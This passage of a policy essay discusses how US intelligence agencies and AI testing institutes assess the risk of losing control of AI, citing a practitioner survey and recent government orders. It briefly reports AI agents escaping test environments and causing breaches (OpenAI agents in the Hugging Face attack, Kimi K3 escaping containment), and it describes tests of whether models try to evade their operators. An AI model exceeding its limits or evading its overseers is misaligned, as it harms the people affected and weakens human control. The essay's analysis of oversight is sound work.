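Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner make a related argument in their foreword to the survey report *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led some of the Pentagon's early work on AI, and Reiner runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They believe national security practitioners already understand the risks of AI fairly well, but that their institutions have not acted on that understanding. They cite Andrew Marshall, for decades the Pentagon's leading long-range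 strategist, who thought the most dangerous error was to misjudge your own institution's ability to adapt.

Shanahan and Reiner's criticism would apply to threat assessments, though they do not mention them. The agencies' analysts presumably read the same research as everyone else. If many analysts privately think loss of control is a serious possibility, Congress and the public would learn something important from seeing that view in print.

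After the breaches, most political demands were for explanations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that advocacy groups wrote to the White House and Congress asking for a federal investigation, and that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing. An investigation establishes what happened, but Congress would not necessarily learn from it how likely the next breach is or whether a foreign laboratory has the same problem.

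The strongest objection to an intelligence estimate is that the agencies would be guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no odds because experts disagree so widely, and intelligence analysts have no better evidence. A text that 18 agencies had to agree on might well end up as vague as the two sentences in the annual report, and it might stay classified.

This objection is serious but not decisive. An estimate does not need to give a single number, and agencies that disagree with the majority can record their dissent. Describing the disagreement, and what evidence would settle it, would be more useful than saying nothing.

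### What 111 practitioners think

The survey gives some idea of what such an exercise might find. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The 111 respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

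| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; about a quarter said at least 10% |
| If an AI agent exceeded its limits, could its operators detect this, step in and restore safe behaviour? | 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up; 26% thought it difficult or impossible; none was highly confident |
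| What are the main threats from advanced AI to US national security? | 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three |
| When will AI match human abilities in general? | 63% expected this by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |

The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people.

The report's 87 per cent figure is easy to misquote because it appears twice, once for respondents who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of losing control and once for those who work or have worked for the US government. The two groups overlap but are not the same. If everyone answered the question, about 97 people gave a chance of 10 per cent or more, and at least 83 of them were current or former officials. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, is therefore accurate.

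On its web page, the Institute for Security and Technology says that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 per cent is the median probability that respondents gave, which means that half of them thought loss of control at least that likely. The report's version is more careful and is the one to use.

The web page also describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a phrase the report's summary leaves out. A respondent who had only the shorter wording in mind could have counted a temporary escape, like the one at OpenAI, as a loss of control.

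More than 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey measures the opinions of people who already think about AI for a living rather than those of typical officials. Shanahan and Reiner write that they chose a sample size meant to keep the audience from being "overly biased in either direction", but sample size cannot prevent that bias. If people who worry about AI are more willing to answer 70 questions about it, a sample of 1,000 would be just as skewed as one of 111.

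Only 21 per cent of the respondents had experience in the intelligence community, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' description of them as "the very people who write threat assessments" is true of some of them at most. Nearly half had worked for the Defense Department and more than a third for the State Department.

The survey closed on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, so the high estimates can't be a reaction to that news. Respondents would probably give higher estimates if asked the same questions today.

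In another widely quoted result, 61 per cent of those who answered both questions rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure includes anyone whose estimate equals their limit, such as someone who would accept a 5 per cent risk and thinks the risk is 5 per cent. The authors' claim elsewhere that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit therefore goes a little too far.

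Both sides of the argument about warning can cite the survey. Respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat, and the agencies also put most of their effort there. But the median respondent gave loss of control a one in three chance, while ODNI does not give a probability for it. A threat assessment could, without contradiction, rank misuse first and also give loss of control a substantial probability.

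The results also suggest that a formal estimate might not be very useful. The median respondent's answer was 33 per cent, which is "unlikely" under ODNI's rules. If the agencies' analysts agreed, they would have to write that AI was unlikely to operate outside human control within ten years, and many readers would take this as good news. The middle half of the answers would range from "very unlikely" to "likely", which is too wide to guide a decision.

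### The case for the testing institutes

Opinion alone may not produce a reliable estimate of the risk of losing control of AI. The main argument for having bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, assess that risk is that they can collect better evidence. They can put a model in a controlled environment, give it a chance to evade its operators, and see how often it tries.

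Many researchers already treat assessing the risk of losing control of AI as a technical research problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate section on it, next to its sections on evaluating AI systems and building secure places to test them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy, rather than the intelligence agencies, test advanced models and gather evidence on the likelihood of loss of control, among other dangers.

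Shanahan and Reiner also lean this way. They say respondents agree that the government lacks a "dedicated, independent capacity" to test AI, and they advise companies to help build one before spending more on the race for better models. CAISI already tests models, so the complaint must be mainly about the scale and independence of the testing.

Technical bodies can also publish quickly. On 4 August 2026, in the middle of that summer's disclosures, the UK AI Security Institute released a report on a security incident, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite. The American and British intelligence services do not seem to have published anything comparable.

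But these bodies have spent much of their effort on other risks. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard Kennedy School study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that the American and British institutes are concerned mainly with biological, chemical and cyber risks. Those are forms of misuse, so a government that asked the institutes to assess loss of control might find that they had the same priorities as the intelligence agencies. Casper's description fits the British institute less well, because it also works on control and alignment.

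Independence is also a problem. CAISI depends on developers for access to models, and it has had to stop publishing its assessments, so it does little to fill the gap in the public record.

The institutes are also badly placed to find out what happens inside foreign laboratories. Among the incidents of 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list a WIRED report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped containment. A Western institute can test a Chinese model if it can get a copy, but it can't tell from the copy whether the company has had a recent accident, whether it told Beijing, or how Chinese officials reacted. Intelligence services routinely investigate questions of this kind.

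Therefore, neither the institutes nor the agencies can produce a complete assessment alone. Britain has at least brought specialists from both into MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre. The United States has tried several arrangements.

### What Washington has asked the agencies to do

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. It told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. The risks the institute had to test for included "system autonomy" as well as cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The NSA was to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Department of Energy was to lead on nuclear risks.

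The memorandum gave ODNI the more traditional task of reviewing the government's intelligence priorities with the National Security Council's staff, so that the agencies would get better at spotting foreign threats to the American AI industry. The administration took autonomy risk seriously enough to order tests for it, but did not ask its intelligence chief to assess it.

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute that June. Trump's June 2026 memorandum covers many of the same subjects as Biden's. It instructs the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI, so the two presidents differ less on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

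Congress has mostly asked for protection against theft and sabotage. The intelligence authorization for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, directs the NSA to produce guidance on defending AI technology from both. This work is useful, and it may indirectly reduce the risk of losing control, since a stolen model could end up with people who run it carelessly. But like the threat assessments, it focuses on hostile actors.

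The same defence act gave the broader question to the Pentagon by setting up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee is to study where AI is heading, including systems that match human abilities in general, and plan how the department should govern and oversee advanced AI. Its report is due at the end of January 2027. The subject is closer to a forecast of frontier capabilities than anything Congress has requested from the intelligence agencies, but the committee's work is mainly about what the armed forces should do.

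In June 2026 the government went beyond studies and restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A measure like this is based on the judgment that a model is so capable that sharing it freely would risk misuse. It does not reduce the risk of a model misbehaving for an authorised American user, and the agents that caused the breaches that summer were running under their own developers' supervision. It could even make that risk harder to study if allied testing institutes also lost access.

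CIA Director John Ratcliffe has made a nuclear comparison in the debate over AI. Such comparisons convey that AI is important, but they don't specify which nuclear danger the speaker means: an enemy using the weapon, a rival building it first, or the weapon going off by accident. Only the accident resembles loss of control, since the other two dangers come from adversaries.

Shanahan and Reiner use a nuclear example that fits the third danger much better. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Shanahan and Reiner named their project, the AI Risk Barometer, partly with his dilemma in mind. The example also favours the testing institutes, because it was physicists who worked out whether the atmosphere would burn. Spies could find out how far Germany's bomb programme had got, but they couldn't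 answer Compton's question.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force alongside his job as Director of National Intelligence. This is the closest the United States has come to putting one official in charge of both the intelligence agencies and the government's dealings with AI companies. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the president's announcement, which names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

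Nobody from CAISI is on that list. The force may still consult the centre, but an assessment of loss of control would need the centre's test results more than input from the head of the personnel office.

Clayton is a lawyer who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat, though Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that he has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and told an interviewer that in such cases "you better get your arms around it".

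The force's report is to recommend what role the government should play in AI. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters, the force's review of how companies report breaches will also consider how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. This review is the part of the force's work most relevant to loss of control. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a government that relies on companies to report such incidents voluntarily will usually learn of them late.

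Better reporting would also make forecasts possible. If companies had to report every case in which an agent left its test environment, analysts could track whether these cases were becoming more frequent or more serious, and estimate how likely they were in the coming year. Cyber agencies already forecast in roughly this way.

Early accounts suggest that the force is more interested in policy than in forecasting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 19 October the force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Gold also found that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

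An advantage of the arrangement is that Clayton can order an intelligence assessment and, as head of the force, ask companies and other departments for information that the agencies could not collect in secret. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes the new role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. American intelligence agencies normally keep out of such policy decisions so that they can report on them honestly.

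The new vocabulary could also cause confusion. On 29 September Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, including reports. The order does not depend on any change in the technology. Klippenstein said in September that the 2026 assessment did not mention superintelligence. If ODNI follows the order in the next edition, the term may appear on many pages, but most of those passages will probably be about the chips, drones and Chinese ambitions that earlier editions discussed under the term AI.
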